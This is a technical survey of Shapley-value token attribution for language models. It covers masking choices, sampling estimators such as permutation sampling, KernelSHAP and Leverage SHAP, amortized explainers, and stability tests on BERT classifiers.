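# Amortized Shapley value estimation for token attribution in language models

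## Shapley values for tokens, and what it means to amortize them

Token attribution explains a single output of a language model by scoring how much each input token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one unit) contributed to it. If a classifier gives a film review a 97% probability of being positive, an attribution might credit most of that to "superb", a little to "entertaining" and nothing to "the". Developers and auditors use the scores to check whether a model relies on relevant words or on accidental patterns in its training data.

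Shapley values are one way to compute such scores. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups whose members earn something together, as a fair way to divide the joint earnings. They have unusually strong mathematical support, but computing exact scores for a single paragraph would take more runs of the model than any computer could complete. Faster estimates exist, but they change with the random numbers used to compute them. Amortized estimation is a response to both problems. A researcher trains a second model once to predict the scores directly from the text, and each new explanation then takes a single run of that model.

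### Tokens as players

For text, the players are the L tokens of an input, and the payoff is one number from the model. For a classifier, this number is usually the probability or raw score of one class, most often the predicted class. For a model that writes text, someone first has to choose which number to explain. The value function v(S) is the number the model returns when all tokens outside the set S are masked. Computing each value takes one model evaluation, meaning one forward pass on one masked input.

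Many explanation methods start from a function of this kind. All 26 methods covered by *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) do, and they differ in how they hide a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they condense the results into one score per feature. The Shapley value is a way of doing the condensing:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

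Here N is the set of all tokens, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i. The square bracket is the token's marginal effect, which is the change in the output when token i is added to the tokens in S. If the tokens are revealed one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before token i. The Shapley value is therefore the token's average marginal effect over all the orders in which the tokens can be revealed.

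Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions together. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked one. Symmetry requires two tokens that have the same effect in every context to receive the same score. The dummy condition gives zero to a token that doesn't change the output in any context. Additivity requires that if one payoff is the sum of two others, each token's score for it is the sum of its scores for those two. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, point out that additivity lets an analyst find what pushed a classifier towards one class and away from another by computing the scores for both classes and subtracting.

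Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the same formula differently in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered all explanations that add a base value and one term for each visible feature. The terms must be Shapley values if the sum has to match the model's output, absent features have to contribute zero, and a feature's score can never fall when its contribution grows.

### A worked example: "not good"

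Take a sentiment classifier and the two-token input "not good", with invented numbers. With both tokens masked, the classifier returns a probability of 0.5 that the text is positive. With only "not" visible it returns 0.4, with only "good" 0.9, and with both 0.1. Two tokens can appear in two orders:

| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
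| "good" first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two values sum to −0.40, which is the fall from 0.5 to 0.1, as efficiency requires.

The word "good" matters to this classifier even though its Shapley value is only 0.05. It raises the output by 0.4 when it appears alone and lowers it by 0.3 when it appears beside "not", and the average of these two effects is 0.05.

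A second calculation gives the same scores and makes the cancellation easier to see. Alone, "not" contributes −0.1 and "good" +0.4, so if the two effects simply added up, the classifier would return 0.8 for the pair, but it returns 0.1. The difference of −0.7 comes from the combination, and the Shapley value splits it evenly, −0.35 to each token. "Not" therefore scores −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45, and "good" scores 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds on the general form of this result, in which every combination of features has its own effect, split equally among the features in it.

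The even split also explains why only one formula satisfies the four conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If a payoff appears only when every member of some group is present, the dummy condition gives outsiders nothing, and symmetry and efficiency together give the members equal shares. Any value function is a weighted sum of such payoffs, so additivity (in a form that also allows scaling) determines the attributions for every value function.

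The conditions do not take grammar into account. Symmetry splits the −0.7 equally between "not" and "good", because neither token produces any of it without the other. A linguist would probably say that "not" reversed "good" and assign the whole −0.7 to "not", giving scores of −0.8 for "not" and +0.4 for "good". Those scores also sum to −0.40, and many readers would find them more informative, but they violate symmetry.

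### The cost of exact values

The example used four model evaluations, one for each subset of two tokens. An input of L tokens has $2^L$ subsets, and every token's score uses the same evaluations, so the exact calculation takes $2^L$ of them. When the model is a black box, none can be skipped, because every subset has a nonzero weight in the formula. Twenty tokens need 1,048,576 evaluations, and a hundred need about $10^{30}$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. The structure of decision-tree models allows an exact calculation in reasonable time, but access to a language model's outputs does not. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* that the general problem is NP-hard. This means that no known method avoids this kind of explosive growth in computation.

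In practice, everyone estimates Shapley values, usually by averaging over a random sample of orders or subsets. This takes far less computation than calculating them exactly, but still a lot. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021) gives an example with 512 tokens and only 20 sampled orders, which requires 10,240 passes for one explanation. After 195 such explanations, the passes exceed those used to train the classifier, assuming 100,000 training examples and ten epochs.

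### What a missing token means

A token cannot be absent from a language model's input as cleanly as a player can be absent from a game. Ren and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty in applying Shapley values to neural networks. Most models do not accept an input with missing parts. One early approach trained a separate model for every subset of features, which removes the ambiguity but is impractical for any sizeable model. The alternative is to put something in place of the missing token.

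Yang and colleagues and Schwarzenberg and colleagues both put the padding token, a filler normally used only to make texts the same length, in place of a removed token. Other options are to delete the token, which shortens the sentence and moves the remaining tokens to new positions, or to substitute neutral wording. Chen and Guo combine deletion and substitution in an example with FinBERT, a language model for financial text, using its outputs to compute a sentiment score between −1 and 1. A statement about strong earnings for the quarter scored about 0.94. To create the baseline, they deleted "strong", replaced "earnings" with "financial statement" and changed "this quarter" to "this year". The baseline scored about −0.04. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the phrase about the quarter, which add up to the 0.98 difference between the two scores.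 The 0.05 is the effect of "earnings" compared with "financial statement". Its effect compared with a padding token could be quite different, and both values would be correct.

So the choice of mask is part of the definition of a token's Shapley value. In the "not good" example, suppose we delete tokens instead of padding them, and the classifier's output with both tokens removed rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the other three outputs stay the same. The score of "not" then moves from −0.45 to −0.55, and that of "good" from +0.05 to −0.05. The score of "good" changes sign even though the classifier, the text and the output of 0.1 for the full text are unchanged.

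Researchers disagree about whether one mask can be the right one. Ren and colleagues think it can. They consider the function $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$, where its output is $w$. Setting $x_p$ to 2 or $x_q$ to 3 makes the product zero, so these are the natural baseline values for representing absent inputs, and with them each input scores $w/2$. If both baselines are 1, the scores become $-w$ and 0. Ren and colleagues call the second result incorrect and propose a procedure for learning better baselines from the network itself. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar example with a changed baseline, and hold that both answers are valid and belong to different comparisons.

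For text, the second position is easier to accept. An analyst can read the switching-off values from the constructed function's formula but not from a language model, and a learned substitute is itself an estimate that needs checking. But the analyst can always state the mask along with the scores and refuse to compare scores from different masks.

Masked texts also look unlike anything in the model's training data. There is no reason to expect a classifier trained on whole reviews to give sensible output when 30 of a review's 40 tokens are padding. Heavily masked inputs are common in the calculation. A token is equally likely to occupy every position in a random order, so for a 40-token review, half the weight in each token's score falls on contexts in which fewer than 20 other tokens are visible.

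The available measurements of the damage come from images. Ren and colleagues measured the effects that remain or newly appear after masking, as a ratio to the effects in the original image. Lower ratios are better. Setting pixels to zero gave a ratio of 1.17 on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 0.66 on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), against 0.22 and 0.12 for their learned baselines. Black patches can form edges and lines that the network treats as new content. Runs of padding tokens could plausibly do something similar in a language model, but the image results can't establish whether they do.

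One remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible content, given what remains visible, and average the outputs. This keeps the inputs realistic but requires modeling what content is plausible. It also changes the quantity again. According to Sarpong and Commey, filling the gaps based on the visible features gives the same value function as filling them without regard to those features only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence never are.

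### Paying once

Amortizing Shapley values means doing a large computation once and reusing the result for many later texts. A researcher first runs a computationally intensive sampling method on thousands of texts to obtain reference scores, which stand in for exact Shapley values, and then trains an amortized explainer to predict those scores from the text alone. (One variant trains on a different objective and needs no reference scores.) The explainer then scores every token of a new text in one pass, without running the model being explained on any masked input.

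Amortization can only work if explanations resemble one another across inputs. Yang and colleagues expect this resemblance because, in sentiment classification, the same kinds of emotional words matter in review after review. But a word's contribution also depends on its context. A dictionary with a fixed score for "good" would fail on the "not good" example, which is why the explainers for text are language models that read the whole input.

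Whether training an explainer saves compute depends mostly on how many explanations are needed. If the explainer needs N reference explanations and training it takes little compute by comparison, direct sampling uses less compute for anyone who wants fewer than about N explanations in total. Yang and colleagues found that roughly 5,000 reference examples were enough for good performance on restaurant reviews, so an auditor with 200 documents to examine has little reason to train an explainer, while a company that must explain every decision of a busy classifier has a strong one. An explainer is also specific to one model, one mask and one choice of output, because changing any of these changes the scores it should predict.

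Exact Shapley values satisfy efficiency and the other conditions by construction, whereas predicted scores satisfy them only as far as training succeeded. Schwarzenberg and colleagues do not present their trained explainers as a new explanation method. They offer no guarantee of accuracy on new data, and they advise against using them in critical cases where an explanation must have guaranteed properties.

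### Stability, accuracy and faithfulness

An explanation can fail in several ways, each with its own test. Seed stability is how closely two runs of a method agree when they differ only in their random seed. Accuracy is how closely an estimate matches the exact Shapley values, or the reference scores for ordinary texts, whose exact values nobody can compute. Faithfulness is how well the scores predict what the explained model does when someone removes or changes tokens.

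In the "not good" example, an estimator can be correct on average and still be unstable. If it draws one of the two orders at random, it scores "good" at −0.3 on some seeds and +0.4 on others. The average over many seeds is correct, but any single run is far off and a second run may reverse the sign. Stability alone isn't enough either, since a program that returns zero for every token is perfectly stable but worthless.

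A trained explainer makes no random draws when it explains a text, so repeated runs on the same text give the same scores, and this agreement is not evidence that the scores are accurate. For example, the explainer that Yang and colleagues trained on Yelp restaurant reviews returned the same scores every time, but its ranking of tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Runs that are all close to the exact values must also be close to each other, but runs can agree even when all of them are far from the exact values.

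Faithfulness is harder to judge, because even exact Shapley values can do badly on it. The exact value for "good" is +0.05, which suggests that removing the word would lower the output slightly, but removing it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4. Leave-one-out scoring, a simpler method, measures how much the output changes when a single token is removed from the full input. It gives −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good". By definition, these scores predict the effect of each single removal perfectly, yet they differ greatly from the Shapley values. Whether scores count as faithful therefore depends on which removals the test includes. Yang and colleagues mask the highest-ranked 1% to 20% of tokens and measure how far the classifier's performance drops, counting a steeper drop as more faithful. Because their test also hides tokens with a mask, any odd behaviour the mask causes can affect both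 the scores and the test result.

Schwarzenberg and colleagues treat the faithfulness of the computationally intensive method as the upper limit for an amortized explainer that imitates it. Training may average out some of the random noise in the reference scores, so a good explainer could in principle improve on a noisy reference. But it cannot correct a badly chosen mask, because the mask affected every score it learned from.

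### From game theory to trained explainers

Shapley's 1953 formula reached machine learning through sampling. Castro and colleagues published a sampling method for the general problem in 2009, and a year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to the predictions of individual classifiers. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP, which recovers the values for all features at once by weighted linear regression on masked inputs. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) introduced the first trained explainer in this line, which predicts how much the explained model's error grows when one feature is removed, rescaled so that the scores for an input sum to one. With p features, this takes only p + 1 evaluations per training example, but the targets are leave-one-out scores rather than Shapley values. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) accordingly lists CXPlain with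 the methods that remove individual features and KernelSHAP with those that compute Shapley values. Schwarzenberg and colleagues brought trained explainers to text in 2021, with sampled Shapley values among their targets. They believed they were the first to propose learning attributions from data, although CXPlain had done much the same two years earlier. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed for tables and images that an explainer can learn Shapley values without a precomputed set of them. Yang and colleagues returned to precomputed scores in 2023 after finding FastSHAP hard to adapt to text. Their explainer took less than 50 milliseconds on a review for which KernelSHAP with 200 masked inputs took about 3.5 seconds.

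## Estimating reference values by sampling

For texts longer than about 20 tokens, the reference scores used to train an explainer are themselves estimates. Researchers obtain them mainly by permutation sampling or KernelSHAP. Later estimators mostly improve on these methods by choosing better masks or by using a simpler model to cancel part of the random error.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

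1. Evaluate the model on the fully masked input.
2. Draw a random order of the L tokens.
3. Reveal the tokens one at a time in that order. Evaluate the model after each step and record the change in output as the marginal effect of the token just revealed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders, then average each token's m recorded effects.

Each order yields one marginal effect per token, and each context appears with the probability it has in Shapley's formula. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible random draws equals the exact value. It also satisfies efficiency for any m, because the changes within each order add up to the required total.

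The m orders share the first evaluation and need L more each, so SVS-m takes mL + 1 model evaluations. Every order also ends at the full input, so storing that output saves another m − 1 evaluations. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) instead draws separate contexts for each feature. This roughly doubles the number of evaluations, to 2mL, because each marginal effect needs two of its own.

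On a 150-token review, SVS-25 uses 3,751 evaluations, or about 25 per token. KS-25 uses 27 (25 masked inputs plus the full input and the fully masked one), or 0.18 per token. The labels don't reflect this difference because the 25 counts orders in SVS-25 and masks in KS-25. A fair comparison for SVS-25 on this review would be KS-3749, which also uses 3,751 evaluations. Yang and colleagues measured 183.72 seconds per Yelp review for SVS-25 and 1.92 seconds for KS-25 on the same type of graphics processor.

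Part of the time difference comes from the software. Yang and colleagues point out that permutation sampling works through each order step by step, while KernelSHAP can process its masks in parallel. But each order fixes all its masks in advance, so an implementation of permutation sampling could also process them in parallel.

The study used SVS-25 for its reference scores, following the sample size recommended in Captum, its explanation library. At 184 seconds each, 5,000 reference explanations take about 255 hours of processor time.

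### The size of the sampling error

In the "not good" example, a single order gives "good" a score of either +0.4 or −0.3, each 0.35 away from the exact value. The standard error after m orders, the typical distance between the estimate and the exact value, is therefore 0.35/√m, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

If "good" comes first in k of the m = 25 orders, the estimate is (0.4k − 0.3(25 − k))/25. This is negative, and so has the wrong sign, when k is 10 or less. The probability of that is 21%, the same as getting at most 10 heads in 25 tosses of a fair coin.

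| Orders (m) | Standard error for "good" | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.07 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.035 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.0175 | 0.2% |

Shapley values for a two-token input can easily be computed exactly, so sampling is unnecessary. For a long review, as in the two-token case, the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of evaluations, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations.

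The other token has the same standard error, because its marginal effects of −0.1 and −0.8 also lie 0.35 from their average. But its estimate never has the wrong sign, because both effects are negative. Sampling error matters most for tokens whose scores are close to zero or to each other, and a long review contains many such tokens.

In general, the variance of a token's estimate, the square of its standard error, is the variance of its marginal effects divided by m. A researcher can calculate it from the effects already recorded. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) use such an error estimate to decide when to stop. Sampling continues until the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest score. In the example that gap is 0.5, so the standard error has to fall to 0.005, which takes 4,900 orders. A tolerance of 10% takes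 49 orders.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP approximates the value function by an additive one, in which each visible token i adds a fixed amount $\beta_i$ to the output on the fully masked input. The best amounts solve

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<L}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

where the weight is the Shapley kernel,

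$$\mu(S)=\frac{L-1}{\binom{L}{|S|}\,|S|\,(L-|S|)}.$$

The constraint on the sum is the efficiency condition. When the regression includes all subsets, its solution is exactly the vector of Shapley values. Charnes and colleagues published this link between Shapley values and regression in 1988.

For "not good" the regression has two data points. "Not" alone changes the output by −0.1 and "good" alone changes it by +0.4. Without the constraint, the best fit would use these two numbers, which sum to 0.3. The constraint requires a sum of −0.4, which is 0.7 lower. Because both data points have the same weight, the best fit under the constraint subtracts 0.35 from each number, which gives −0.45 and 0.05 as before.

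With more tokens, KernelSHAP samples m masks with probability proportional to μ and solves the regression on only those masks. The constraint uses the model's outputs on the full and fully masked inputs, so the method requires m + 2 evaluations, each of which contributes to every token's score.

For a 150-token review, the regression must find 150 scores. Each mask supplies one equation and the constraint supplies one more, so a unique answer requires at least 149 masks. KS-25 uses only 25, so infinitely many sets of scores fit its data perfectly. With slightly more than 149 masks, the answer is unique but can still vary widely when a few masks change.

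When the answer isn't unique, the software has to select one. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, follow a common convention of giving each token an equal share of the total and adding the smallest adjustments that fit the data. This pulls all scores towards the equal share. If the classifier were additive, KS-25 would preserve, on average, only about 25/149 (17%) of each token's deviation from the equal share, because the random masks treat all tokens alike. Averaging many KS-25 runs would not remove this error.

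### Bias, variance and paired masks

Covert and Lee proved that the original KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the exact values as the number of masks grows, but no one has shown that it is unbiased. KernelSHAP multiplies the inverse of a matrix, computed from the sampled masks, by a vector computed from the same masks and their outputs. The matrix and the vector are each unbiased, but inverting the matrix and multiplying it by a vector that depends on the same masks can introduce bias.

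They also constructed a provably unbiased version. The matrix depends only on how often tokens are visible together, which follows from the sampling probabilities, so they calculated it exactly and estimated only the vector. In 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset, most of the error in both versions came from variance. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version.

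They then counted how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy, using 100 predictions from each of four tabular datasets. The fastest estimator on each dataset counts as 1:

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
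| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without pairing, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original, because the errors in the original's two sampled quantities are related and largely cancel. If the value function is exactly additive, the original returns the exact scores once it has enough independent masks. The unbiased version still has random error in that case because it combines an exact matrix with a noisy vector.

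Paired sampling evaluates each mask together with its complement, so each token is visible in exactly one of the two inputs. It made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. Covert and Lee proved that pairing lowers the variance of unbiased KernelSHAP when the value function meets a certain condition, which not every function does. They found a similar reduction for the original version in their experiments.

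*PolySHAP* (2026) later explained why pairing works so well. Paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features. For 150 tokens, that regression would have 11,175 extra terms, and pairing gives the same scores without fitting them.

Pairing each mask with its complement removes all sampling error due to two-token combinations such as "not good", once there are enough masks. The constraint fixes the sum of the two outputs that an additive model predicts for a pair, so only the difference between the outputs affects the fit. Suppose two tokens produce an extra effect w when both are visible. This effect adds w to the difference when one mask shows both tokens, and nothing when each mask shows one of them. An additive model that assigns w/2 to each token reproduces both cases exactly, and w/2 is also the Shapley split. Combinations of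 three or more tokens still cause error.

The same trick works for permutation sampling. If "good" comes first in one order, it comes second in the reversed order, and the average of +0.4 and −0.3 is exactly 0.05. The reverse of a random order is also a random order, so the estimate stays unbiased.

### Choosing masks by leverage score

The Shapley kernel gives the highest weight to masks that show or hide almost all tokens. With 150 tokens, 18% of the masks KernelSHAP draws show or hide exactly one token, and only 13% show between 50 and 100. Musco and Witter call sampling with these probabilities a heuristic and instead use leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression.

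Calculating leverage scores for a table with $2^L$ rows normally takes a lot of computation, but here the score of subset S is simply $1/\binom{L}{|S|}$. All subset sizes then have the same total probability, so the algorithm draws a mask by picking a size between 1 and L − 1 uniformly at random and then a random subset of that size. The share of masks with only one visible or one hidden token falls from 18% to 1.3%, while the share with 50 to 100 visible tokens rises to 34%.

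The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, also uses paired sampling and avoids drawing the same mask twice. For a fixed probability of failure, a number of evaluations proportional to L log L + L/ε is guaranteed to keep the squared error below εγ times the squared size of the scores. The factor γ depends on the value function and is the ratio of what the best additive scores fail to reproduce to what they reproduce beyond an equal share for every token. For "not good", γ is 1.96, so the additive scores miss almost twice as much as they capture beyond that equal share. The guarantee is weakest for texts in which words strongly modify each other. Later work extended guarantees of this kind to KernelSHAP.

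Musco and Witter tested the method on eight tabular datasets, using tree models whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. The average error was about half that of the SHAP library's optimized KernelSHAP, which already pairs its masks. With ten evaluations per feature, the error was 29% to 49% lower on the four datasets with the most features. Removing only the pairing raised the method's error by a factor of about four or more, while allowing repeated masks hardly changed it for inputs with many features. For a text of 150 tokens, pairing is therefore probably more valuable than avoiding repeated masks, and it takes only a few lines of code.

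### Correcting the estimate with a simpler model

Choosing better masks reduces the sampling error in advance. Another approach estimates the error from the masks already drawn and subtracts it. This requires applying the same masks to a simpler model whose exact Shapley values are available. If the estimate for a token is too high in the simpler model, it is probably too high in the real one too.

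ControlSHAP, the method of Goldwasser and Hooker, applies this idea, which statisticians call control variates. The simpler model is a Taylor expansion, an approximation built from the explained model's derivatives at the input. The method estimates both models' scores with the same masks and computes

$$\hat\phi_i^{\text{CV}}=\hat\phi_i^{\text{model}}-\alpha\bigl(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}}-\phi_i^{\text{approx}}\bigr).$$

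The bracketed term is the approximation's known error, and α scales it. The best α reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%.

The gains varied accordingly. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 40 inputs from each of five tabular datasets, repeating each estimate 50 times with 1,000 sampled subsets. Their setting closest to a fixed mask token used a value function that filled in missing features without regard to the visible ones. In that setting, the change in variance for neural networks ranged from an 86% reduction to a 1% increase. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that the quadratic approximation is poor when a network's output changes steeply.

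The method could in principle carry over to text when a language model's weights are accessible, because we can then compute derivatives with respect to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. A model that returns only its outputs doesn't provide these derivatives. Even with them, the tabular results give little indication of how well a Taylor expansion would predict the effect of hiding half a review.

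Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, avoid derivatives by learning the simpler model f from the sampled outputs. Their method, Regression MSR, computes

$$\tilde\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S}\bigl[v(S)-f(S)\bigr]\,w_i(S).$$

The first term is the exact Shapley value in the simpler model. The second uses m sampled subsets to estimate the difference between that value and the Shapley value in the original model. The weight $w_i(S)$ is positive when token i is visible and negative when it is hidden, so each evaluation contributes to every token's score. The weight also corrects for the probability of drawing S.

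Without f, this estimator is maximum sample reuse (MSR), which performs poorly. If a classifier returns about 0.9 for every mask, all the true scores are near zero, but MSR estimates each one as the difference between two large weighted sums that cancel only on average. Subtracting a good f from the classifier's outputs first leaves small numbers to average. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), unbiased KernelSHAP is a special case of MSR, which helps to explain its high variance.

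Regression MSR is biased if it fits f and corrects it on the same masks, because the errors it measures are then too small. If f is also linear, the correction is zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP. Cross-fitting avoids this bias. The researcher splits the masks into, say, ten parts, fits f on nine, corrects it on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been used once for correction, and averages the results. This takes no extra evaluations of the explained model.

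Witter and colleagues compared the estimators on eight tabular datasets with 40 evaluations per feature. The cross-fitted version with a linear f had an average error 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's. This increase from removing bias is small compared with the factors of 24 and more in Covert and Lee's experiments. With decision trees as f, the average error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's.

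The results for trees probably overstate the method's accuracy. For datasets with 30 or more features, the explained model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, because exact values were otherwise infeasible to compute. Trees should imitate a random forest more easily than they would a language model. On the smaller datasets, the explained models were neural networks, and the tree version still had the lowest error on several of these datasets. With few evaluations, it did worse than KernelSHAP because the trees had too little data to learn from.

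Thies and colleagues extended the approach to scores for combinations of features. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction step improved Shapley values for single features but often worsened the scores for larger combinations. They used the same masks for fitting and correction, so their estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased, as cross-fitted estimates are. Reporting the trees' own Shapley values without the correction is riskier, because those values may never converge to the right answer. Researchers still use such uncorrected proxies for long prompts, where few evaluations are available.

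### Choosing an estimator for a fixed budget

| Estimator | Unbiased? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Yes | Marginal effects that change with context |
| KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP | No, but consistent | Outputs that additive scores cannot reproduce |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | Yes | Large outputs that cancel only on average |
| ControlSHAP on permutation sampling | Yes, if α does not depend on the sampled masks | Poor fit of the Taylor expansion |
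| Regression MSR, cross-fitted | Yes | Poor fit of the learned model |
| Regression MSR, same masks for both steps | No, but consistent | Poor fit of the learned model |
| Learned model without correction | No, and not consistent | Poor fit of the learned model |

Bias matters more in training labels than in a single explanation, because training can average out random errors but not systematic ones, such as KS-25's bias towards equal shares. Covert and Lee measured a small bias, but their result does not show that the bias stays small in runs with fewer masks than tokens.

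The tabular rankings may also not hold for text. Yang and colleagues found SVS-25 more stable than KS-8000 on Yelp reviews, even though KS-8000 uses about twice as many evaluations on a 150-token review. But the KernelSHAP they describe draws every mask independently, so their result doesn't show how a paired version would perform.

For a budget of B evaluations and a text of L tokens, the choice depends on B/L and on the purpose:

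- Below one evaluation per token, none of these methods can give reliable token scores. Scoring sentences instead of tokens reduces the number of players, though it also changes the question.
- For training labels, permutation sampling with reversed orders is the safest default. It needs at least 2L evaluations and assumes nothing about the shape of the value function. Cross-fitted Regression MSR is the alternative when the budget reaches about 40 evaluations per token.
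- For a single explanation with roughly 5 to 40 evaluations per token, Leverage SHAP has the best tabular evidence. It is worth comparing with permutation sampling on a few texts first.
- Above about 40 evaluations per token, Regression MSR with trees is worth trying if the trees predict the outputs on held-out masks better than a linear model does. Cross-fitting already sets those masks aside, so the check needs no further evaluations.

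## Testing whether the estimates are stable

Rerunning KernelSHAP or permutation sampling with a different seed directly tests how much the scores depend on the random draws. When Yang and colleagues did this for text classifiers, two runs of KernelSHAP at commonly used sample sizes gave almost unrelated rankings of the same tokens.

### The test procedure

1. Choose a set of inputs and fix the explained model, the mask and the output to explain.
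2. Run the estimator on each input with several seeds, keeping the budget the same.
3. Rank the tokens by score in every run.
4. For each pair of runs on the same input, compute the Spearman correlation of the two rankings and count how many tokens appear in both top-k lists.
5. Average the results over pairs and then over inputs.

The explained model must return the same output each time it receives the same masked input. Otherwise the test also measures the model's own randomness, which is mainly a problem with generated text. Step 3 must use either signed or absolute scores. Words that oppose the predicted class rank at the bottom under signed scores, but the strongest of them rank near the top under absolute scores, so the choice can change the test's result.

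Spearman correlation weights every position in the ranking equally, but most readers look only at the top. Suppose two runs on a 150-token review rank the first five tokens identically and the other 145 at random. Their correlation is about 0.10. If the runs differ only in that one reverses the first five, the correlation is 0.9999. Top-k overlap measures agreement among the top tokens directly, but it should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random rankings of L tokens have k²/L top-k tokens in common on average. For k = 5, that is 0.17 tokens in a 150-token review and 0.63 in a 40-token sentence pair.

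### Results for BERT classifiers

Yang and colleagues tested two publicly available classifiers based on BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate text. One classifier labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other performs the MNLI task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team took 500 inputs from each dataset and ran every estimator with five random seeds. The stability experiments took more than 2,000 hours in total on one A100 graphics processor.

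| Dataset | Estimator | Spearman | Shared top 5 | Shared top 10 | Squared error | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | KS-25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.45 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| Yelp | KS-200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 3.47 |
| Yelp | KS-2000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 4.38 | 0.03 | 33.40 |
| Yelp | KS-8000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 6.93 | 0.01 | 123.29 |
| Yelp | SVS-25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 7.02 | 0.01 | 183.72 |
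| MNLI | KS-25 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| MNLI | KS-200 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 4.37 | 0.07 | 2.04 |
| MNLI | KS-2000 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 6.09 | 0.03 | 20.39 |
| MNLI | KS-8000 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 7.74 | 0.01 | 89.48 |
| MNLI | SVS-25 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 7.46 | 0.02 | 128.07 |

With KS-200, two explanations of the same Yelp review share about one of their five top words. Yang and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.40 between runs as the minimum acceptable level and say that reaching it takes roughly 33 seconds per input. In their own table, however, KS-2000 reaches only 0.37 on Yelp in that time. The threshold is also lenient, since at 0.37 half of the top five words change from one run to the next.

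SVS-25 has the highest correlation on Yelp, but KS-8000 has the larger top-5 overlap, probably because the two estimators distribute their errors differently. In permutation sampling, a word such as "the" has marginal effects near zero in every context, so its estimate hardly varies and it stays in the middle of the ranking. KernelSHAP fits all the scores in one regression, so whatever the additive model can't reproduce affects the score of every token, including the unimportant ones. On MNLI, KS-8000 matches SVS-25 on correlation and has higher values on both overlap measures. Which estimator is more stable therefore depends on whether the user needs the whole ranking or only the top few words.

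About a third of the top five words change between runs even with SVS-25, the method Yang and colleagues use to compute reference scores for their amortized explainer.

### Why a small squared error doesn't mean a stable ranking

On Yelp, KS-25 has the lowest squared error between runs in the table (0.00) and the lowest correlation (0.04). Both results follow from the size of the scores. If all the scores in both runs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a token's score can change by at most 0.02 between runs, so the mean squared difference is at most 0.0004, regardless of how the tokens rank in each run. KS-25 tends to produce such small scores on long reviews, where it pulls every score towards an equal share of the total.

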